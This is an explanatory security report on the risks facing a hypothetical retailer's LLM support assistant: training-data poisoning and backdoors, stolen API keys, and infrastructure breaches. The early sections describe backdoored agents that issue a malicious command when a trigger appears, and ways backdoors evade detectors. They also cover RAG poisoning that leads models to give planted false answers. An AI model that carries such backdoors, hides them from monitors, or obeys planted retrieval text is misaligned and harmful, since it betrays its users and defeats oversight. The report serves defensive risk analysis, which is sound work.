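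Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. With the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of requests for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string worked on only 10.5% of requests, even in the largest model. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of command-line tasks without a trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

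The two papers differ in too many ways to compare directly, but their opposite trends have a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can correct a bias that those conversations bring out, but it doesn't change the response to a trigger that never appears in them. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that clean training teaches the agent to use its tools without correcting what it learned about the trigger. If so, routine training would tend to remove the poison that testers could have found anyway and leave the backdoors.

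The 0.1% in the agent experiment came to about 500,000 documents, so the headline numbers together don't show that 250 documents can take over an agent. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Counting any success in 32 attempts also favors the attacker, although an attacker who can keep trying does have that advantage in practice. Success rose with model size throughout the range they tested, which is worrying, but the largest model had four billion parameters, far fewer than the models a cloud company would sell to a retailer.

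### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Methods for finding backdoors have improved, at least for people who have the model's files. In 2024 Anthropic showed that a simple detector could use a model's internal activity to predict almost perfectly when a backdoor was about to act. The detector worked on models that Anthropic had deliberately backdoored. It monitors a model as it runs, so it can't detect a backdoor until the trigger appears.

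*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft researchers that tries to find the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message, which often makes the model repeat some of its training examples. It then collects strings that recur in this output and tests each one as a trigger. A real trigger tends to make the output unusually predictable and to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt.

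The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising no false alarms on 13 of them. The method is also designed for triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs from this model had anything to do with the backdoor, so a scanner that depends on such leaks would have had very little evidence to use.

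Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, building about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. No method found every backdoor. Three methods that search for a trigger mathematically never recovered one. Trying about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the researchers had added the real trigger to the list of candidates. This is reasonable for a one-token trigger, since a defender could try a model's whole vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible phrase.

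Attackers can also adapt to a published detection method. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of a trigger from a model's weights alone, without running it. When Khilar simulated an attacker who kept the backdoor out of the layers the method reads, the method recovered none of the 16 triggers.

Apart from some ready-made models in Microsoft's test, all these detection studies used backdoors that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Such backdoors may be easier to find than those from pretraining. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) instead studied Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a harmless Latin trigger during pretraining that switches it from English to French. According to the paper, the trigger's signal bypasses the parts of the model that normally represent language, so a defense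 that monitored those parts would miss it.

### What each party can see

The retailer cannot use any of these methods because it reaches its model only through an API. Microsoft says its scanner does not work on such models. The table shows roughly what each party could examine.

| Party | Training data | Model weights | The application's prompts and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Yes, but far too much to read | Yes | Only if it also hosts the model or the platform passes them on |
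| Platform provider | Usually not | Yes, if it holds the files | Technically yes, within its terms |
| Application developer with a hosted model | No | No | Yes |
| Application developer with a downloaded model | Only if the provider published it | Yes | Yes |

The table has no column for the trigger because only the attacker is sure to know it. The model provider could store the poisoned documents without recognizing them. Hu and colleagues wrote theirs as routine technical documents that mentioned the link between the trigger and the command, and these worked better than imitation conversations. The retailer could have the trigger in its logs, in a message that led to an improper refund, and mistake the refund for an ordinary model error.

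This division of evidence makes fault hard to establish. The retailer can show that the assistant did something wrong on a certain date. To show that poisoning was the cause, it would need the provider to search the training data for whatever was unusual about that message, and the provider may have little reason to do so for a single complaint.

### What provenance and testing can establish

A buyer could ask for better evidence in advance, but it will most likely get a model card, in which the provider describes the model's intended uses, test results and, often in broad terms, training data. A card helps the buyer choose a model and gives it a statement to refer to later. However, the card contains only what the provider knows, so even an honest provider will leave out a backdoor it overlooked.

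Dataset lineage is a more detailed record of where each part of a dataset came from and how it changed on the way to the model. It is probably most useful after a provider learns that a source was poisoned, because the provider can then work out which of its models trained on that source. It is weaker as a guarantee against poisoning. In the expired-domain attack, a record of web addresses would have stayed accurate while the pictures at those addresses changed, which is why the hashes were necessary.

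Signing protects a model's files after training. The provider computes a hash of the finished files and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and check the files against the hash. If the check succeeds and the private key is safe, nobody has altered the weights or added malicious code to the files since they were signed. The check can't detect poisoning from the training data, because that happened before the signing. A poisoned fine-tune also passes if an attacker signs and uploads it under their own name, so the buyer has to know whose signature to expect. Someone also has to perform the check when the model is loaded. For the retailer's assistant, that can only be the platform provider, which would also need to protect the loaded model from flaws in the serving software.

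That leaves acceptance tests, which the retailer can run itself. They should catch a model that is generally bad at the job, and they might catch one that gives biased answers. Hughes and colleagues found that some backdoors shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10%, but seeing the shift required a clean version of the same model for comparison. Acceptance tests are very unlikely to find a hidden trigger. If a trigger would appear by chance in one customer message in a million, a team that tries 10,000 realistic messages has about a 1% chance of including it. Testing odd-looking strings instead may not help much, because attack research has moved towards triggers that blend in with legitimate requests, according to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026).

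A hosted model can change without the retailer doing anything. If the retailer repeats the same tests on a schedule, a sudden difference in the results is at least a reason to ask the provider what happened.

### Data that the application team controls

Everything so far concerns data that the retailer never touched. But if the retailer fine-tuned a model on its past support conversations, customers would have written half of the training text, and some of them might have written it to poison the model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, so a large volume of honest conversations is no defense. Only the retailer can decide which conversations go into the training set, so this threat belongs in the retailer's threat model.

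An attacker can also poison the documents a model retrieves, which requires no training. The retailer's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it looks up passages and puts them in the prompt. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who can add a few texts to the collection but can't read it or query the model. The attacker picks a question and a false answer. The search must retrieve each planted text for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it.

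In the best-known test by Zou and colleagues, the collection held 2,681,468 clean texts, and the attacker added five for each target question. The attack produced the false answer for 97% of the questions, even though the attacker had no access to the search system. Five texts can be enough because the model sees only the handful of passages that the search returns, typically five in these experiments, so a successful attacker may have written everything the model reads on the subject. Rephrasing the question and screening for unnatural text, two of the defenses the researchers tried, did not stop the attack.

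The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but the attack is still a standard test. *GuardRAG* (October 2026), a paper on defenses, reports results against three attacks, two of which are versions of PoisonedRAG. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cut the number of planted texts to one per question. Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a related attack succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3 and in 14 of 15 against Llama 4, though 15 scenarios are too few for the exact rates to mean much.

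The search method affected the attack more than the choice of model did. In the same paper, the attacker's documents reached the model together in 38% of attempts when the system searched by similarity of meaning alone, and in none when it also matched keywords. That result may not hold against an attacker who plans for keyword matching. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested a different attack against several defenses combined. The attack still succeeded 25.6% of the time, and responses took six times as long. A shop with customers waiting for answers might not accept that delay.

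An easier defense is for the retailer to control what enters its collection of product documents. These experiments leave that out by design, since they all assume an attacker who can already add text. The documents come from the retailer's own staff and suppliers, so it can decide who may change them, keep a history of changes and exclude customer reviews. It can't do this for the order database, because customers fill in some of the fields. The developers should therefore treat any delivery note that the assistant reads as untrusted text.

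### What the retailer can reduce and what it must trust

The retailer can do more to limit the consequences of poisoning than to prevent it. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run than to guarantee clean training data, and they suggest measures such as minimal permissions and human confirmation of risky steps. The retailer's approval rule for large refunds is already such a control, provided the developers enforce it in ordinary code. The code should also fetch only the logged-in customer's record, since a model can't reveal other people's orders if it never receives them.

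These limits don't cover everything the assistant says. A poisoned model could still give a customer dangerous advice about a product or steer shoppers towards a competitor, because the approval rules don't apply to its replies. The retailer could have staff read a sample of conversations, which would probably reveal bad replies that the model gives often, but not a rare one that appears only in response to a trigger.

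For the rest, the retailer depends on other companies. It can ask the model provider how it screens web data and whether it scans finished models for backdoors, and ask the platform provider whether it checks signatures when it loads a model. The answers may help the retailer choose between suppliers, but it can't check from its side of the API whether they are true.

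## Stolen API credentials

The retailer's second assumption is that its API key stays secret, which is its own developers' responsibility. The provider has more influence over what happens after a theft, because it decides what the key can access and whether to limit spending.

### What a key permits

An API key in Microsoft's Azure cloud is a string of 52 random letters and numbers, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit against a group of key thieves. Google's documentation explains that its standard keys tie a request to a project for billing but don't identify the caller. If a thief sends the retailer's key, the request appears to come from the retailer.

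A thief can use the key to run the model at the retailer's expense, and may be able to pick a more expensive model than the assistant uses. The retailer's standing instructions don't restrict the thief, because they are part of the retailer's own prompts. Heavy use can also exhaust the account's quota, which limits how much work the provider will do for it in a given period, and then the assistant stops answering customers.

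Some keys also give access to stored data. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes keys for Gemini, Google's family of models, that give access to any files and cached text the owner has stored through the service. The retailer's order database has a separate login, so the key alone doesn't unlock it. But if the developers had uploaded past support conversations to fine-tune a model, a thief might be able to read them. Some services also let a key holder read logs of earlier prompts, while others don't.

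### How keys escape

Developers often type a key into source code while testing and later publish the code. Thieves run programs that search public repositories for keys, and according to Microsoft's complaint, the same programs work in any private repository a thief gets into.

Anyone who downloads a mobile app or web page can extract a key inside it. In *[Urgent] ~$2200 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from leaked client-side key*, a post on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small app describes losing a key this way. The retailer avoids this leak as long as only its own server calls the model.

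A malicious package that a developer installs can also steal keys by searching the developer's computer for credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a supply-chain attack in which intruders went from a developer's machine to full control of the victim's cloud account in less than 72 hours. They used a language model to automate the search for credentials. Developers' computers may now hold more keys, since AI agents need API tokens and database passwords to work, as Security Ledger (2026) points out.

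Attackers can also steal keys from suppliers. Developers often store keys with the company that hosts their website, so an intruder there could collect many customers' keys at once.

Finally, a thief can steal a login instead of a key. When a user signs in, the service issues a token showing that the user has passed its checks, and someone who copies the token may not need the password or the second factor. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* (2025) mentions attackers who got past multi-factor authentication with stolen tokens. Azure customers can view their keys in the Azure web portal, so someone with a stolen login could view them too.

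### Why a prompt-focused threat model misses the theft

The retailer's diagram shows customers sending messages to the assistant, which sends them to the model. A thief with the key sends text directly to the model from another computer, a path that isn't in the diagram. This text bypasses the retailer's prompt filters, and the retailer's conversation logs look normal. The owner of the small app reported that none of the traffic behind the $2,200 bill had involved the app or its users.

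The provider does see the requests, but they carry a valid key. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another forum post, a user disputes a $6,909 bill and quotes Google's support staff as saying that any usage not caused by Google's own error is generally "valid usage". The provider can notice that a quiet account has suddenly become busy or has started using a different model, but it can't be sure that a thief is responsible, because a product launch might look similar. The retailer would know whether it had launched anything, but it might not check its usage until the bill arrives.

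### How many keys are exposed

The largest count comes from GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets (keys, passwords and other credentials). Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Part of the increase is because developers made 43% more public commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub. Leaked AI secrets per commit rose by about 27%.

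GitGuardian cites 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. GitHub's push protection feature blocks code containing secrets it recognises, but keys from newer vendors are more likely to get through. A customer who chooses a new provider may therefore lose this safeguard, which is run by GitHub rather than by the customer or the provider.

A leaked key does no harm if its owner has already revoked it. The best figure on revocation covers all secrets, not just AI keys. According to daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks as 29M secrets* (2026), 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 still hadn't been revoked in 2026. Security Ledger attributes such delays to fear of outages, since revoking a key stops every program that uses it. The daily.dev summary also reports that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets,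 so counts from public code probably miss much of the problem.

GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, and a leaked key may belong to an abandoned, unfunded experiment. The figures are good evidence that developers often lose control of keys, but they don't measure how likely a thief is to find and use a particular company's key.

### When the provider changes what a key can do

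For more than a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Google Maps weren't secret and could go directly into a web page. Leon, who works at Truffle Security, a company that sells secret-scanning software, discovered that if anyone later turned on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, existing unrestricted keys could call Gemini too, and that Google didn't warn the keys' owners.

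This could easily happen to the retailer. Suppose it put a Google map on its store-finder page three years ago, and last month a developer turned on Gemini in the same project to try it out. The map key, which any visitor can read in the page's source, would now also work as an API credential for Gemini. The assistant's threat model wouldn't list this key, because the assistant doesn't use it.

Leon searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found 2,863 live Google keys with this problem. Some belonged to large financial institutions, security companies, and Google itself. This count is much smaller than GitGuardian's but is a better measure of actual exposure, because these keys worked. It covers only one provider's keys on crawled web pages.

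Leon reported the problem on November 21, 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behavior was intended. Google initially classified the report as a "Customer Issue", which made customers responsible for a problem they had no reason to know about. After seeing examples from its own websites, Google reclassified the report as a "Bug" on December 2 and soon began blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini.

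The general fix took longer. Google stopped accepting unrestricted keys for Gemini on June 19, 2026, according to its notice to developers (Google, 2026). *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (Truffle Security, 2026) describes the remaining step, Google's plan to reject all standard keys by September. The replacement keys, called auth keys, work only with Gemini by default, and each is tied to an account whose permissions the owner can limit.

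### The market for stolen access

The theft of model access has been called LLMjacking since May 2024. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* described intruders who broke into a system through a known flaw in its web software, took its cloud credentials and tried them on ten hosted AI services. Sysdig, which sells cloud security, estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. It also noted that most discussion of attacks on language models had been about prompts and training data.

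Some actual bills have since been larger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The victims included retailers. Companies usually call in a firm like Mandiant for serious incidents, so typical losses are probably smaller.

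Mandiant found that some criminals specialise in stealing access while others run gateways that pool the stolen accounts and resell them. Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 concerns an operation of this kind. In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited images, and it found that the group had stolen keys from several customers. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into those who wrote the tools, those who supplied them (often at several price levels) and those who used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024, seized a website and named four defendants the following February.

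Microsoft says in its announcement that the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but in its complaint it says the exact method is unknown for some of the keys. Even with full access to its own records, then, a provider may be unable to tell a customer how the customer's key was stolen.

Microsoft discovered the thefts because the thieves generated prohibited content. Three users it identified later had gained access but apparently produced nothing prohibited. If the whole group had also avoided prohibited content, the first warning might have been a customer's bill. Microsoft can also suspend a customer's access after severe or repeated abuse, so the retailer could lose its assistant because a stranger used its key to make prohibited images.

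### A two-day bill of $82,314

The costs of a stolen API key can fall on a small customer. On February 11 and 12, 2026, somebody used the Google Cloud API key of a startup run by three developers in Mexico to run Gemini text and image models. The charges came to $82,314, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*. The startup normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services, so its average daily charges over those two days were nearly 7,000 times the usual amount.

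It is unclear how the thief got the key. TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that some people online said the developers had uploaded it to a public repository, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it. Truffle Security lists the case as a consequence of the flaw Leon found, which would place more of the blame on Google.

The developers asked Google for relief from the bill. A Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials under the platform's shared-responsibility model, which sets out how security tasks are divided between Google and its customers. Google had not reduced the startup's bill as of March 5, when Tech Newsday published *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).

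One of the developers argued that a platform should stop or verify charges when spending becomes this abnormal. Customers should be able to choose whether that happens, because cutting off a paying customer by mistake might also do serious damage, but at the time of the theft they had no such choice. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) reports that Google introduced monthly spending caps for Gemini projects on March 16, and notes that OpenAI had dealt with this gap long before.

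In May, *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) described two other customers with unauthorized charges, and Google reimbursed both after publication. Two cases can't show whether publicity affected the outcome, but they suggest that Google has some discretion over refunds. A retailer shouldn't count on a discretionary refund when it estimates its residual risk.

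### Controls and who can apply them

The table divides the main controls between the retailer and its provider. In most rows, the retailer can act only if the provider has built the feature.

| Control | The retailer's part | The provider's part | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret storage | Keep the key out of code and apps, and limit who can read it | None, though many sell a storage service | Theft from the server that uses the key |
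| Narrow permissions | Limit the key to one service and to the retailer's own network addresses | Offer these limits, preferably by default | Use of the key from the retailer's own servers |
| Short-lived credentials | Replace the key with tokens that soon expire | Issue the tokens | An intruder who can request new tokens |
| Hard spending cap | Choose the amount | Stop requests when spending reaches it | Spending below the cap |
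| Anomaly alert | Choose a threshold and have someone on call | Supply usage data quickly | Any spending before someone responds |
| Automatic revocation | Be ready to install a new key | Search for leaked keys and disable them | Use of keys stolen in private |

For the retailer, limiting the key to its own network addresses may be the most useful of these. Its assistant runs on servers with known addresses, so the provider could reject the key from anywhere else. Google offers this limit and also lets owners restrict a key to certain websites. Leon thinks the website restriction can be bypassed, so it is weaker protection for a key in a public web page.

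Providers don't always make the safer option the default. Microsoft advises customers with live applications to use its identity service, Entra ID, instead of keys, or at least to replace their keys regularly. Yet Microsoft states in the same complaint that keys are the default for most Azure services. A team that accepts the default may not notice that it has made a security decision.

Short-lived tokens protect well against leaks in old code, because a token has probably expired by the time a thief finds it. They help less against someone inside the systems that request them. In the 72-hour attack described above, the intruders exploited the trust between the victim's cloud platform and a service that builds and releases software. That kind of trust often exists so that nobody has to store a permanent key.

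Alerts tell someone about the spending but don't stop it, and they may arrive late. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a forum post about a $14,000 bill at a small Brazilian tire shop, reports that the billing data took 10 hours to appear. That is one user's account, but the retailer could ask its provider how long its own billing data takes. A "spending limit" may not be a hard cap either. Johnson reports that Google intends to keep its policy of automatically expanding spending limits, which could let the limit rise as a thief spends more.

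Even revoking a key by hand requires preparation. To avoid an outage, Google recommends creating a new key, updating the application and only then disabling the old one. During a theft at $100,000 a day, each hour the old key stays active costs about $4,200. The retailer should decide in advance whether to pay that or let the assistant go down, and who may make the decision at night.

### An illustrative bill for the retailer

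Suppose the retailer's assistant makes 500 requests an hour at an average of two cents each. That is $10 an hour, or $7,200 in a 30-day month. A thief gets the key on a Friday at 8 p.m., halfway through the month, and sends 20,000 requests an hour to a more expensive model, at 10 cents each. The bill is then

requests per hour × price per request × hours until the requests stop,

and the first two terms give $2,000 an hour. These are invented figures, but $48,000 a day is close to Sysdig's estimate and to the rate in the Mexican case.

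If nobody looks at the account until Monday at 9 a.m., the thief has 61 hours and spends $122,000. An alert helps if someone is on call. If the billing data takes 10 hours to appear and an employee takes two more to wake up and revoke the key, the loss is $24,000.

Suppose the retailer has set a hard cap of $10,000 a month. It has already spent $3,600, so the thief can spend about $6,400 before reaching the cap, which takes a little over three hours. This assumes the provider counts spending as it happens. If the cap relied on the same delayed billing data as the alert, the thief could keep spending for another 10 hours, adding $20,000 to the bill.

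| Arrangement | Hours of theft | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, noticed on Monday | 61 | $122,000 |
| No cap, alert with someone on call | 12 | $24,000 |
| $10,000 cap, enforced 10 hours late | about 13 | about $26,400 |
| $10,000 cap, enforced immediately | about 3 | about $6,400 |

The table leaves out that the assistant also stops working when the thief reaches the cap. If nobody notices until Monday, customers go without it for most of the weekend. A lower cap would reduce the possible theft but might also shut the assistant down during a busy sale. The retailer can shorten these outages by adding an alert, so that someone can replace the key and raise the cap the same night.

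Assuming the same 2% yearly chance of theft as earlier, the expected loss is $2,440 a year if nobody notices until Monday. With the immediate cap, it is $128 plus the cost of the outage. The cap also makes the risk easier to own because it gives a manager a maximum loss to agree to, $10,000 in a month.

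## Attacks on hosting, serving software and hardware

The retailer's third assumption, that the host is sound, covers more than the other two. A request from the assistant passes through the program that serves the model, its libraries, a container, an operating system, and the processors and memory. Several companies may run or supply these layers, and each company also has office systems where an intruder could start.

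Encrypting the connection protects a request only on its way to the server. A computer has to decrypt data before it can work on it, so the prompt, the reply and the model's weights are normally all readable in memory while the model runs. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the operating system, the hypervisor (software that lets several virtual machines share one physical server) and the cloud company's administrative tools can all reach this memory. An attacker who takes over any of these can read or change the data.

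### Suppliers' business systems

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through third-party software and reached meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages.

Anthropic confirmed the access but described it as less serious. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also said that the agents didn't reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) notes that they did reach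 some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

The two companies mostly disagree about how much the access mattered and whether Cathedral had permission for it. Cathedral benefits from a dramatic result because it wants to supply AI security tools to governments and companies, while Anthropic benefits from a minor one. If Anthropic is right, an attacker with the same access could not have changed a customer's model, but could have used a customer's account details to write a convincing email in Anthropic's name asking for a key. The customer would have had no way to notice the intrusion itself, and only Anthropic and its software supplier could close the route in.

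Fireworks AI hosts open models for more than 10,000 customers, some of whom lost more in the same month. On October 6 Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the statements that Fireworks and its customers later published. Fireworks said at first that the intruder had taken secrets customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed their datasets. On November 9 it reported that the intruder had also accessed datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts.

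By then, a second breach had occurred through one of Fireworks' suppliers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and used it to reach those machines a day later. A customer could have examined Fireworks carefully without learning that this cloud company existed.

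On October 7, an intruder read driver's license data from a cloud storage area that Uber had built for its vendor Fireworks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). Fireworks had noticed the first breach a day earlier but did not tell Uber until October 9. Uber's own alerts never fired, probably because the intruder was using Fireworks' valid credentials. State notices list about 7,870 affected people in three states, and Uber has not given a total. Fireworks says it found no impact on its inference product, the part that answers customers' requests, so a threat model that covered only requests and replies would have missed the whole incident.

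Notion, which makes workplace software, heard later still. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) dates the first warning, which concerned only synthetic test data, to November 2. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there the day after. On November 6 Fireworks told Notion that the intruder might have taken customer data as well. This turned out to be transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, which the intruder had already taken when Notion responded to the first warning.

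The retailer can take a useful precaution before any breach by deciding what a supplier gets to store. If the team has uploaded past support conversations to evaluate a new model, it should list that copy as an asset and delete it when the evaluation is over.

It is harder to estimate how many suppliers have poor security. eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Black Kite, which sells ratings of companies' security, found critical unpatched vulnerabilities at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies. Black Kite scanned these companies from outside. Such a scan typically infers what software a machine runs from information exposed to the internet, then compares it with lists of known flaws. The result can be wrong if the machine's owner has fixed a flaw without changing the version number. The scan also doesn't show whether the machine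 serves a model or an old marketing page, and it doesn't cover anything behind the company's firewall. The figure is a reason to ask a supplier about patching, but it isn't the probability that an attacker could reach the retailer's prompts.

### Ray and the network it was designed for

Ray, an open-source framework developed by Anyscale, spreads AI work over a cluster of linked machines. Its Jobs API accepts programs from users and runs them on the cluster. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, attributes Ray's vulnerability to a missing authentication step in the Jobs API, which lets anyone who can reach the API over the network run code on the machines.

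The public catalog of software flaws lists this as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Ray's makers disputed the entry because the Jobs API is meant to run submitted programs, and they had designed Ray for a controlled network where only trusted people could submit them. On this view, a stranger who runs code on a Ray cluster is exploiting the cluster owner's mistake, and Ray itself is working as intended.

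Many owners made that mistake. In the first campaign, which the security company Oligo called ShadowRay, attackers looked for Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach. De Yeager's *ShadowRay 2.0* dates this campaign to between September 2023 and March 2024. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps records of known attack campaigns, states that the attackers stole computing power and exposed sensitive data.

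*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign that Oligo's researchers detected in early November 2025, after the earlier one had been exposed. The attackers used the same flaw to turn clusters into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that spread by itself from cluster to cluster. The botnet mined cryptocurrency on the clusters' graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation when a model runs. By January 2026, according to Toyama, several established botnet families had adopted the flaw.

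eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* reports that Oligo also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first discovery. The increase came after the first campaign had become public. An exposed server isn't necessarily hijacked, and some may be test machines or decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers.

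During the second campaign, no patch was available, so BeyondMachines advised owners to isolate their Ray servers from the public internet and check them with Anyscale's tool for finding open ports. In November 2025, Anyscale added token authentication to Ray in version 2.52 but initially left it off by default. Owners who hadn't read the security instructions could therefore install that version and be no safer than before.

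Anyscale was right that a cluster on a closed network is safe from strangers, and only the cluster's owner can keep the network closed. But Anyscale couldn't check whether owners did so, and the software worked just as well when they didn't. After the first campaign, it was clear that thousands of installations were not on closed networks. Turning authentication on by default at that point would probably have prevented more attacks than another warning.

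The retailer could depend on Ray without installing it, because the company that hosts its model might use it. An intruder who can run code on the host's Ray cluster could read prompts, steal credentials stored there or alter replies. The retailer might notice slow replies if the intruder mines cryptocurrency, but not an intruder who only reads data. If the host knows the network port is open, it can fix the problem in an afternoon by closing the port.

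### The libraries underneath

Ray is one of hundreds of components that LLM applications can depend on. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) tried to map these dependencies in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*. They collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face and read the file where each one lists the libraries it requires. They then looked up what those libraries require, and continued until they reached packages that require nothing else.

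This produced 8,862 libraries, counting different versions separately. The applications listed 6,089 of them directly. The other 2,773, or 31%, were included only because other libraries needed them, so a developer who reviews only the listed libraries would miss them. Ma and colleagues found 1,229 entries for the libraries in a public vulnerability database. One application that summarizes news articles depended on more than 20 libraries, many with critical flaws.

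The study is less useful for judging which parts of an application are most dangerous. It recorded only 18 risk issues for datasets, but no public database of dataset flaws exists. The researchers instead had to search user discussions for keywords such as "toxicity" and "misuse". Libraries may look worse partly because people keep better records of their faults. A listed flaw may also be harmless in an application that never uses the faulty function. Applications on Hugging Face, many of which are probably demonstrations, may be less well maintained than a retailer's.

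An attacker can also put malicious code into a library instead of looking for a flaw in it. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM among the incidents of the preceding few weeks. LiteLLM is a library that lets an application call many providers' models through one interface, so it typically handles the API keys for all of them.

Libraries are the one layer in this section that the retailer partly owns even when it rents the model. Its developers can list and update the libraries in the assistant, including the indirect ones. They can't do this for the libraries in the platform provider's serving software, and they usually don't know what those are.

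### Neighbors on the same machine

Cloud companies keep prices down by running several customers' work on the same machines. These customers, called tenants, are not supposed to be able to affect one another. Often each tenant's software runs in a container, a package that has its own files but shares the operating system with other containers. If a program escapes from its container, it may reach everything else on the machine.

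In May 2024, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw of this kind in Replicate, a service that runs models for its customers. Wiz's researchers uploaded a model package containing their own code, as any customer could. From inside their container, they found a way to interfere with a queue that carried other customers' requests, which would have let them read those customers' prompts or change the replies. Wiz had reported the flaw to Replicate in January, and Replicate fixed it before the disclosure.

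The retailer would have had little chance of noticing such an attack. Its logs would contain only the prompt it sent and the reply it received, and a tampered reply looks much like a model's ordinary mistake. Customers had nothing to install afterwards because the repair was entirely in Replicate's systems.

GPUs add their own weak points. Slides on GPU security from the Southern California Linux Expo (2026) describe a leak in which the processor didn't clear part of its memory between programs. The leak exposed 181 megabytes for each query to a language model, enough for another program on the same GPU to reconstruct the model's answers. The slides also mention critical flaws in the toolkit that connects containers to GPUs. A program could use these flaws to take over the host machine, which would let one tenant copy another's model weights out of memory.

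The recommended defenses are to clear the memory every time, divide the GPU between tenants in hardware, and avoid sharing it between different kinds of work. Only the platform provider can apply these. A customer that rents whole machines can often pay for one that nobody else uses, but when a customer calls a shared model through an API, the provider usually decides what is shared.

### Processors and memory

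Below the software, an attacker can exploit the physics of memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until electrical interference flips bits in nearby rows it has no permission to access. Researchers had studied this on ordinary processors for years. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, the first version for GPU memory, which the university's researchers demonstrated on an Nvidia RTX A6000.

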